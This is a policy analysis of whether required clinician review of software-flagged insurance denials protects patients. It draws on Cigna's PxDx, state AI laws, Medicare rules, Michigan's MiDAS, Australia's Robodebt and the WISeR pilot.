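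CMS limited the criteria that software can apply. Where Medicare's criteria are incomplete, a plan may add its own if it publishes them with supporting evidence. A tool may not apply unpublished criteria or change the published ones over time. For example, a predictive model might learn that patients with a spouse at home leave earlier. A plan that ended coverage for that reason, without asking whether the spouse could provide the care, would arguably be applying an unpublished criterion.

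The memo also covers refusals to pay after treatment. CMS had heard that insurers called these "payment" reviews and claimed that the rules for coverage decisions did not apply, but it disagreed. Before a plan refuses a bill as not medically necessary, a qualified professional must review the decision. A Medicare Advantage plan therefore could not defend batch denials on the grounds that the patient had already had the test.

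CMS proposed separate safeguards for AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025. It therefore still relies on general rules about individual decisions, which apply equally to an algorithm and to a person using a printed table.

### Employer plans require a clinician only on appeal

The ERISA claims regulation covers both requests made before treatment and bills submitted afterwards, as the Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs* explains. It specifies in detail what a first denial letter must contain but does not require a clinician to approve the denial. A first denial that was signed in a batch, or not signed at all, may therefore satisfy the regulation.

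The eCFR's *Claims procedure* requires a health plan to explain the clinical judgment behind a medical denial or offer to explain it free of charge on request. An insurer could therefore print the offer in every letter and have a doctor examine only the cases in which a patient asks.

The regulation also requires safeguards to ensure that decisions follow the plan's documents and treat similar members consistently. A fixed list of codes helps keep decisions consistent. But if the plan promises a decision by a medical director, a denial that the director signs without reading the claim may not follow the plan's documents. The contract language in the Cigna lawsuit raises the same question.

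An appeal must be more thorough than the first review. The reviewer must consider everything the patient submits, including documents the plan did not have the first time. The reviewer cannot consult a health professional whom the plan consulted about the first denial, or that person's subordinate. The plan must also have procedures for identifying the medical experts whose advice it obtained.

A director who signed a batch of appeals without opening them would plainly violate these rules. But even this regulation does not define how much consultation is enough, and the person who makes the final decision does not have to be a clinician.

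Few patients appeal. If all 300,000 PxDx denials from early 2022 had been in employer plans and patients had appealed 5% of them, the federal claims regulation would have required a health professional's opinion on only 15,000.

The federal claims regulation bars disability plans from basing hiring, pay or promotion on how likely someone is to support a denial. The appeals rule under the Affordable Care Act, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), extends a similar ban to most employer health plans. But a target like the one on Cigna's dashboard doesn't obviously break that ban, because the target counts approvals and denials alike.

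If a health plan breaks the claims regulation, the patient can go to court without finishing the plan's appeals, though this mainly helps people with large bills.

### Why state laws stop at self-funded plans

ERISA leaves state insurance laws in force but forbids states to treat an employer's own plan as an insurance company. A state can therefore affect the coverage an employer buys by regulating the insurer, but when the employer pays claims itself, there is no insurance policy between the plan and its members to regulate. The Supreme Court confirmed this distinction in 1990, in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday*.

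If a medical director at Cigna denies two Californians' claims for the same test in one batch, California's insurance rules protect the patient whose employer bought a Cigna policy, but probably not the one whose employer pays its own claims and hires Cigna to process them.

Courts would probably hold that ERISA overrides a state rule about who may decide a member's claim, because deciding claims is the central task of an employer's plan. A state could argue that it is regulating Cigna, a company it already licenses, and not the plan. The Supreme Court has also allowed some state laws that affect what plans pay for services.

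State and federal duties both apply to insured employer plans. The federal claims regulation leaves state insurance law in place unless that law prevents a plan from following the federal requirements. A state can therefore require a doctor's involvement in the first denial even though the Department of Labor does not.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may make those decisions. The reviewer must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment.

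Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial of a claim or prior authorization individually before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, whether a nurse or a computer.

Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, prohibits companies that review care from using an automated decision system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Maryland's HB 820, from the same year, resembles California's law but requires more reporting. Nebraska's LB 77 more narrowly prohibits using an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for a medical denial.

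| State law | Denial by software alone | What the reviewer must examine | Reliance on a recommendation | Records and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Barred | The provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | The tool may not supplant the provider's decision-making | The regulator can inspect the tool; the insurer must review its performance periodically |
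| Arizona HB 2175 | Barred in effect, because a medical director must review each denial | Each denial individually, with no list of documents | The director may not rely solely on one | No specific audit duty for software |
| Texas SB 815 | Barred, even if the system only partly makes the decision | No list of documents in the ban itself | The system may not make any part of an adverse decision | The insurance commissioner can audit the system at any time |
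| Maryland HB 820 | Barred | The tool must use the patient's own clinical information | The tool may not replace the provider's role | The insurer must review the tool at least quarterly and report whether it used one in adverse decisions |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Barred if AI is the sole basis | No list of documents in the ban itself | Allowed if the denial has another basis | The reviewing company must disclose its use of AI |

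None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. Insurance laws more often set deadlines, so that patients do not wait too long for an answer. An insurer short of doctors can meet those deadlines by spending less time on each review.

### A batch signature under each law

Suppose that software marks 50 claims for denial and a doctor signs them all in ten seconds without opening a file.

California's law fits this case best, because the doctor has not reviewed or considered anything about the patients. Cigna says PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm, but the law also covers any "other software tool". The law is harder to apply when the insurer has only the bill, because a doctor who reads the two codes on it could claim to have considered all the information available. California's regulators would then have to decide whether the insurer should have asked for the records before issuing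 a medical denial.

The doctor would also break Arizona's law, since nobody can individually review 50 denials in ten seconds. The law would apply equally to what former Cigna directors called "click and close", because a director who pastes in a nurse's wording relies solely on someone else's recommendation, however carefully the nurse read the record. This would be hard to prove, because a director who took a quick look and agreed with the nurse could leave the same note.

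In Texas, the argument would be over who made the decision. If the software chose the claims and the reason for refusing them, and the doctor added only a click, the software surely made at least part of the decision. But the same wording could also cause trouble for a careful doctor who reads the whole file and gives some weight to a tool's recommendation, because the doctor has arguably let the system partly decide. Texas exempts administrative support, but it may be hard to tell where support ends when a tool ranks or summarizes the evidence.

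A batch of denials would violate Maryland's law if the state showed that an algorithmic tool had replaced the doctor's role. The law's reporting requirement could help the state show this, because a report that an insurer used a tool in thousands of denials would give the regulator a reason to ask how doctors reviewed them.

Nebraska's law gives the insurer the easiest defence. The insurer could argue that the doctor's approval was a second basis for the denial, and a court would have to decide whether approval counts if the doctor signed without reading the file. It could also argue that a fixed list of codes is not an AI-based algorithm.

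Software audits may miss rubber-stamp review altogether, because an inspector could confirm that a code list matches the insurer's published policy without learning what doctors do with the results.

These laws also do little for the patients suing UnitedHealth. Federal law overrides almost all state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so a California nursing home patient in one of these plans must rely on the CMS rule.

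### The PxDx inquiries and a Labor Department lawsuit

In a May 2023 letter, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked Cigna for documents but did not accuse it of a specific violation. The committee can publish what it learns and propose legislation, but it cannot fine an insurer or order it to pay a claim. The state regulators who questioned PxDx can impose fines and order payment under their insurance laws, though mainly for coverage that Cigna insures itself. Maryland's regulator and Washington's insurance commissioner raised concerns in 2023, but neither statement was a finding against the company.

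The Department of Labor has the widest reach over employer plans because it enforces ERISA for both insured and self-funded coverage. Its closest case to Cigna's PxDx is a July 2023 lawsuit against UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers self-funded plans. The department alleged that UMR had denied emergency room claims based only on diagnosis codes, and had for several years denied claims for urine drug tests without determining whether patients needed them.

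The department relied on ERISA's claims rules and on the duty to follow the plan's terms, so it did not have to show that UMR had broken a promise to use a doctor. If a plan covers medically necessary tests, an administrator that refuses every such test has not applied the plan. The same argument would be harder to make against PxDx, because Cigna says it pays 94% of the claims that PxDx checks. UMR later settled, so the case produced no ruling on how closely an administrator must look at each patient before refusing a claim.

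### What CMS checks when it audits a plan

CMS has more direct power over Medicare Advantage insurers because it pays them. In the February 2024 memo, CMS said it expected that year's audits to cover plans serving about 88% of members. Physicians working for CMS would examine denied requests to see whether insurers had followed Medicare's coverage rules. Auditors would also check whether the people who issued medical denials had appropriate expertise.

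Re-reading denied cases is a strong test of whether the decisions were right, but it is weaker at detecting reviews done in name only. If a reviewer reached the correct answer without opening the file, an auditor who looks only at the file and the result would find nothing wrong.

Another audit focuses on the insurer's rules. Under CMS's *Audit Protocol and Data Request Medicare Part C Utilization Management (UM)*, auditors choose services from a list and look for written evidence of how the plan's committee developed its coverage policies for them. The audit could uncover policies stricter than Medicare's, which caused many of the wrong denials the inspector general found in 2022. It would not reveal whether a director followed a good policy without reading the patient's notes.

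Some commenters on the audit plans said the insurers' conduct was the larger problem. According to CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)*, they complained that insurers did not follow the rules when deciding requests and appeals, and that coverage criteria remained hard to find. CMS replied that requests to change its policies were outside the scope of the consultation.

Penalties for breaking the rules range from a warning letter to fines and a ban on enrolling new members. CMS imposed such a ban on Cigna's Medicare plans from January 2016 to June 2017 over failures that included the handling of coverage decisions and appeals. That case predates the current rules and did not involve PxDx, but losing a year and a half of new members costs an insurer far more than reversing the few denials that patients appeal.

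States have their own penalties. In California, regulators can fine a health plan that breaks the rules on reviewing care, and a wilful violation is a crime. A large enough fine could make a $350 denial unprofitable for the plan.

### The federal effort to limit state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI and automated decisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. Under the order, states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

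An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To block one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress would have to pass a law overriding it. Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026, according to KFF.

The effect of such legislation on these statutes would depend heavily on its wording. The House's 2025 provision made an exception for generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions. Arizona's law would probably have survived, because it governs how a medical director reviews a denial, whether the recommendation came from a model, a code list or a nurse. Texas's ban on automated decision systems would have been at much greater risk. California's law contains both kinds of rule, so a court might have struck down its requirements for software and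 kept the requirement that a licensed professional consider the patient's circumstances.

States could also invoke the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 law that leaves most insurance regulation to them. Under that act, a federal law does not override a state insurance law unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. Congress could satisfy that exception by mentioning insurance in the new law, or it could state clearly that the new law overrides the 1945 act.

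Even a broad federal ban on state AI laws might leave much of the protection against batch signatures in place. The California rule at issue in the Cigna case, which reserves medical denials for licensed professionals, is older than SB 1120 and applies whether or not the insurer used software. The Medicare Advantage rule is federal, so the ban would not affect it.

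## Would a required human review change the outcome?

Requiring a clinician to review each denial helps patients only if the clinician sometimes overrules the software. Nobody appears to have tested this in insurance by sending some flagged claims to a reviewer and refusing similar ones automatically. The closest evidence comes from public benefits in Michigan, where software made some fraud findings alone and staff took part in others. In a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, a clinician must confirm each refusal, but the clinician's employer earns money only from refusals.

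### The rival remedies

In June 2023, three months after the first report on PxDx, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that insurers should have a person examine the patient's records before denying care. It also wanted the reviewer to have expertise in the service and no incentive to deny it. The American College of Physicians put more weight on transparency and evidence-based care, according to its *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025). Expertise matters when a reviewer works outside her specialty, as one former EviCore doctor said she often did. More expertise would not have changed the PxDx denials, because the doctors who signed them were qualified but, by former employees' accounts, did not open the files.

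Patient advocates Rachel Madley and Zena Wolf, writing in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered for the Center for Health & Democracy, called for a ban on AI making "care-altering decisions". Such a ban would be hard to draft. If it covered only AI, Cigna could argue that PxDx is a list of codes, not AI. If it covered any software that influences a denial, it might also prohibit a program that only finds the right page of a record. Madley and Wolf also say that regulating algorithms is not enough while denying and delaying care remains profitable.

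Insurers would automate approvals and leave denials to clinicians, as they pledged in 2025. That spares many patients a wait, but it depends on clinicians actually judging the remaining cases, which is in dispute. Lenert and colleagues would rely more on automation. In their proposal, reviewers would publicly test and certify each model against cases that national clinical leaders had already judged. This could catch a faulty tool before it affected any patient, whereas a clinician who sees one file at a time may never notice a pattern of errors.

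Others doubt that human reviewers offer much protection. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) circulated to a global health forum, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human oversight of medical AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They partly blame clinicians' working conditions, which leave them unable to question the AI's output. They would move liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools, and let community bodies suspend harmful ones. The viewpoint is about patient care, but oversight at an insurer is unlikely to be stronger, because a doctor reviewing claims for the payer has less reason to catch a mistake than a doctor treating a patient.

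For insurers, the same doubt about human review is a reason to change the financial incentives of the companies that employ reviewers and to check the results. Proposals published by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) would let independent auditors examine insurers' models and would use the outcomes of appeals to improve the tools. Appeals alone would provide too little information for this, because patients contest so few denials.

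Reviewers can also make a decision worse by rejecting a good recommendation. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes evidence that physicians often dismiss accurate diagnostic suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. A reviewer who frequently overrules the software is therefore not necessarily a good one. Judging a reviewer requires checking both the recommendations they accepted and the ones they rejected.

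### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and used it, among other things, to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* in 2019, taking the claimants' allegations as true at that stage of the case. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between a claimant's file and information from employers and other sources. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. MiDAS could automatically issue a fraud finding against claimants who did not reply within ten days or whose answers fit its definition of fraud.

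Some discrepancies arose because MiDAS could spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly across its weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income afterwards. Averaging assigns $500 to every week, so the worker seems to have hidden income while claiming benefits.

A fraud finding could cost the claimant the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the agency could collect by taking wages and tax refunds. Claimants also had trouble reaching anyone who could correct a mistake. A 2016 report by the state's Auditor General criticized the agency for leaving many phone calls unanswered.

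The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later re-examined the old ones. It reported these results in 2017:

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review, of 22,427 automated findings, had put the share found wrong at 93%.

The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so it is unclear whether staff halved the errors. Staff may have received more of the cases in which the claimant had replied, or in which the evidence was stronger from the start. "Some involvement" could also mean anything from interviewing the claimant to handling one document.

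The percentages count only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so they leave out the people whom staff cleared. Among 100 flagged claimants like those in the automated group, 15 would have committed fraud and 85 would not. If staff reviewed them, caught all 15, and were still wrong in 44% of their findings, they would make about 27 findings, 12 of them against innocent people. They would clear the other 73 innocent claimants, a much larger benefit than the fall from 85% to 44% suggests.

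If the cases sent to staff were stronger, and only 44 of every 100 claimants were innocent, staff who approved every accusation without looking would also have a 44% error rate. The published figures fit both scenarios, so they cannot show how much the staff helped.

Involving a person did not guarantee accuracy. Staff took part in nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later judged wrong. A worker who checked only whether the averaged earnings exceeded the reported income would have repeated the software's mistake, no matter how long the check took.

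The agency's own reviewers eventually reversed most of the automated findings, so people who had the files and were told to look for mistakes could find them. For many claimants, the reversals came years too late. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Australia unlawfully raised welfare debts after it removed manual checks. Its Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income, as reported to the tax office, over the fortnights for which they had claimed welfare. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies in reported income, and could ask an employer when the person had worked. From 2016, the government instead told recipients to disprove the averaged figures, and could raise a debt from the average if they did not. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2019,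 the government conceded in court that an average alone could not establish a debt. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully raised at least A$1.7 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Requiring an official to sign each averaged debt would not have replaced the old check, which was useful because staff could obtain evidence that the software lacked.

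### Who must approve a refusal in WISeR

Medicare's pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as epidural steroid injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can ask for approval first, or provide the service and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays.

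The companies use AI, but CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to conduct a medical review and confirm that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria before the company refuses it. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that the clinician must have an appropriate licence and that a clinician must also review the bills. Neither document sets a minimum time for the review or requires companies to withhold the software's recommendation until the clinician has formed an opinion.

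A company can dismiss a request without medical review if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is missing. The company earns nothing from the dismissal, but the doctor has to start again.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. That conversation must lead to a decision within 24 hours. This second review may protect patients better than the first, because the doctor can supply missing records and explain what is unusual about the case.

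DLA Piper (2026) notes that a provider can formally appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. A denial may therefore never be appealed if the clinic will not risk an unpaid procedure or the patient cannot pay for one.

### How the companies earn money from refusals

CMS calculates the payment for a refused request as follows:

payment = average cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

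The average cost is what Medicare typically spends in the area when it covers the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of such claims that Medicare was already refusing on medical grounds in 2025, so that companies are not paid for savings Medicare made without them. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on a score based partly on accuracy and speed.

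If a procedure costs Medicare $2,000 and the discount is 5%, the company earns $475 for refusing it with a top quality score, $427.50 for refusing it with the worst score, and nothing for approving it. The company therefore loses $47.50 if it has the worst score, but the whole payment if it approves the procedure.

CMS argues that other rules discourage improper refusals. The company receives only one payment per patient for a given service and pays to review resubmissions. It loses the payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if a later appeal succeeds. CMS also says it will audit decisions regularly, and it can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

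These rules go further than the incentives an insurer faces when it refuses a $350 test, but they still depend on somebody challenging the refusal. If doctors overturn 60% of a company's wrongful refusals, its average gain from each one falls from $475 to $190. If each refusal also adds a hypothetical $100 in resubmission costs, the company still makes $90 more than by approving the request. Refusing would stop being profitable only if doctors overturned about 79% of wrongful refusals. The calculation leaves out penalties, which could matter more if CMS applied them often.

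CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. The newsletter campaigns against the pilot, but the actuary's estimates are among the CMS records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. DLA Piper points out that earlier Medicare audits, for which CMS paid contingency fees, led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

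Medicare already pays for some reviews without giving the reviewer a share of each refusal. As Hanson noted in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, it reimburses the regional contractors that normally process its claims for the cost of their reviews. CMS can also change what it pays for the service itself. Think Global Health reports that CMS introduced a flat rate for skin substitutes on the day WISeR began. The flat rate reduces the reward for choosing an expensive product without requiring a reviewer to judge any patient.

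### Approval rates and delays so far

The best figures, from CMS's internal records for the first three months, show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports a 47% approval rate for one Washington contractor through March 30.

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved initially, and the rate rose to 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures quoted in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. If both percentages cover the same requests, physicians approved about 58% of those that were not approved initially (22 of every 38).

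That is the most direct evidence from WISeR that a person can change the outcome, but it is unclear which review changed it. If it was the clinician's check that CMS requires before any refusal, physicians were overruling the software's first result more often than not. If it was a review after a refusal, a clinician should already have confirmed that these requests failed Medicare's criteria. In that case, either the first check failed to recognize many valid requests or the requesting doctors sent better records the second time.

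The American Academy of Sleep Medicine reports that EFF, in its lawsuit, contrasts the Texas rates with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is weak because the Medicare Advantage figure covers prior authorization in general. CMS chose the WISeR services for their history of waste, so a lower approval rate could be right for them.

Ohio's early figures would be little help in assessing human review, because about a month before the launch, the company there, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was not ready and that, until it was, the company would approve every request automatically.

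The companies are supposed to decide within three days. CMS's letters to four of them, which Hanson describes, show how far some fell behind:

| State and company | What CMS told the company in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter on February 6, some for 23 days |
| Arizona, Zyter | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients, CMS wrote on February 27 |
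| Washington, Virtix | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline of February 5 |

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. One request in the CMS records went unanswered for 83 days.

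Patients can wait longer than the companies' own figures suggest. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the 72-hour limit covers only the company's work, and a request sent through a regional Medicare contractor may need extra time to reach the company and for the decision to come back. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in a report critical of the pilot. According to her office, procedures that had taken about two weeks now took four to eight weeks.

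HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington, waited three weeks for a decision on a steroid injection for severe back pain. The company refused it, then approved it four weeks later. The reversal counts as a success for the second review, but by then he had waited seven weeks.

CMS has since acted against Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit and required a corrective action plan, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Patients need timely answers, but a deadline can make reviews worse. A company with hundreds of late cases can hire more clinicians or ask its current ones to decide faster, and CMS's guide doesn't limit how many cases a company may give a clinician per hour.

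The pilot has reduced the use of the services it covers. Researchers compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

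Some of the decline may come from doctors who no longer send requests. A clinician's review cannot help their patients, because there is no request to review.

Congress may end the pilot before anyone answers Neprash's question. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that kept the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

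### What lets a reviewer overrule the software

To change the outcome, the reviewer first needs evidence that the software did not use or may have misread. Australian staff could ask employers when a person had worked, and WISeR's reviewers can talk to the treating doctor. A medical director who sees only the two codes that PxDx has already compared has no basis for deciding differently.

The time needed to read a patient's records varies too much between cases for a quota like the one on Cigna's dashboard to suit them all. Giving reviewers more time also cannot correct a bad rule, such as the six-week requirement that led one insurer to refuse a 91-year-old's MRI.

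The reviewer also needs to be able to disagree without being penalized. *The EU AI Act*, a guide that explains the European law to healthcare facilities, says that people who oversee AI must have the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. NaviHealth's coordinators could approve more days, but former staff said that doing so too often put their jobs at risk. A target can undermine a reviewer's authority even if it never mentions denials. WISeR pays the company, not the clinician, so its effect on individual decisions depends on what the company asks of its staff.

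Without checks on accuracy, an employer has little reason to provide any of this. Bair (2026) proposes in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that each WISeR refusal include a record of the exact coverage criterion the request failed, the missing evidence and any exception that might apply to the patient. A clinician would attest to the review. The treating doctor would know which objections to respond to, and auditors could see whether one criterion accounted for an unusual number of refusals. But software could fill in that record, and a clinician could sign the attestation without reviewing the case.

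Auditors would therefore have to re-read a random sample of cases, including refusals that nobody challenged, without knowing what the software had recommended. The financial penalty for wrongful refusals would also have to be large enough to influence the company. If the penalty were proportional to the share of sampled refusals that were wrong, a company that got half of them wrong would lose half its payments. Under WISeR's present formula, a company with the worst quality score loses a tenth of its payments, unless CMS imposes a further penalty.
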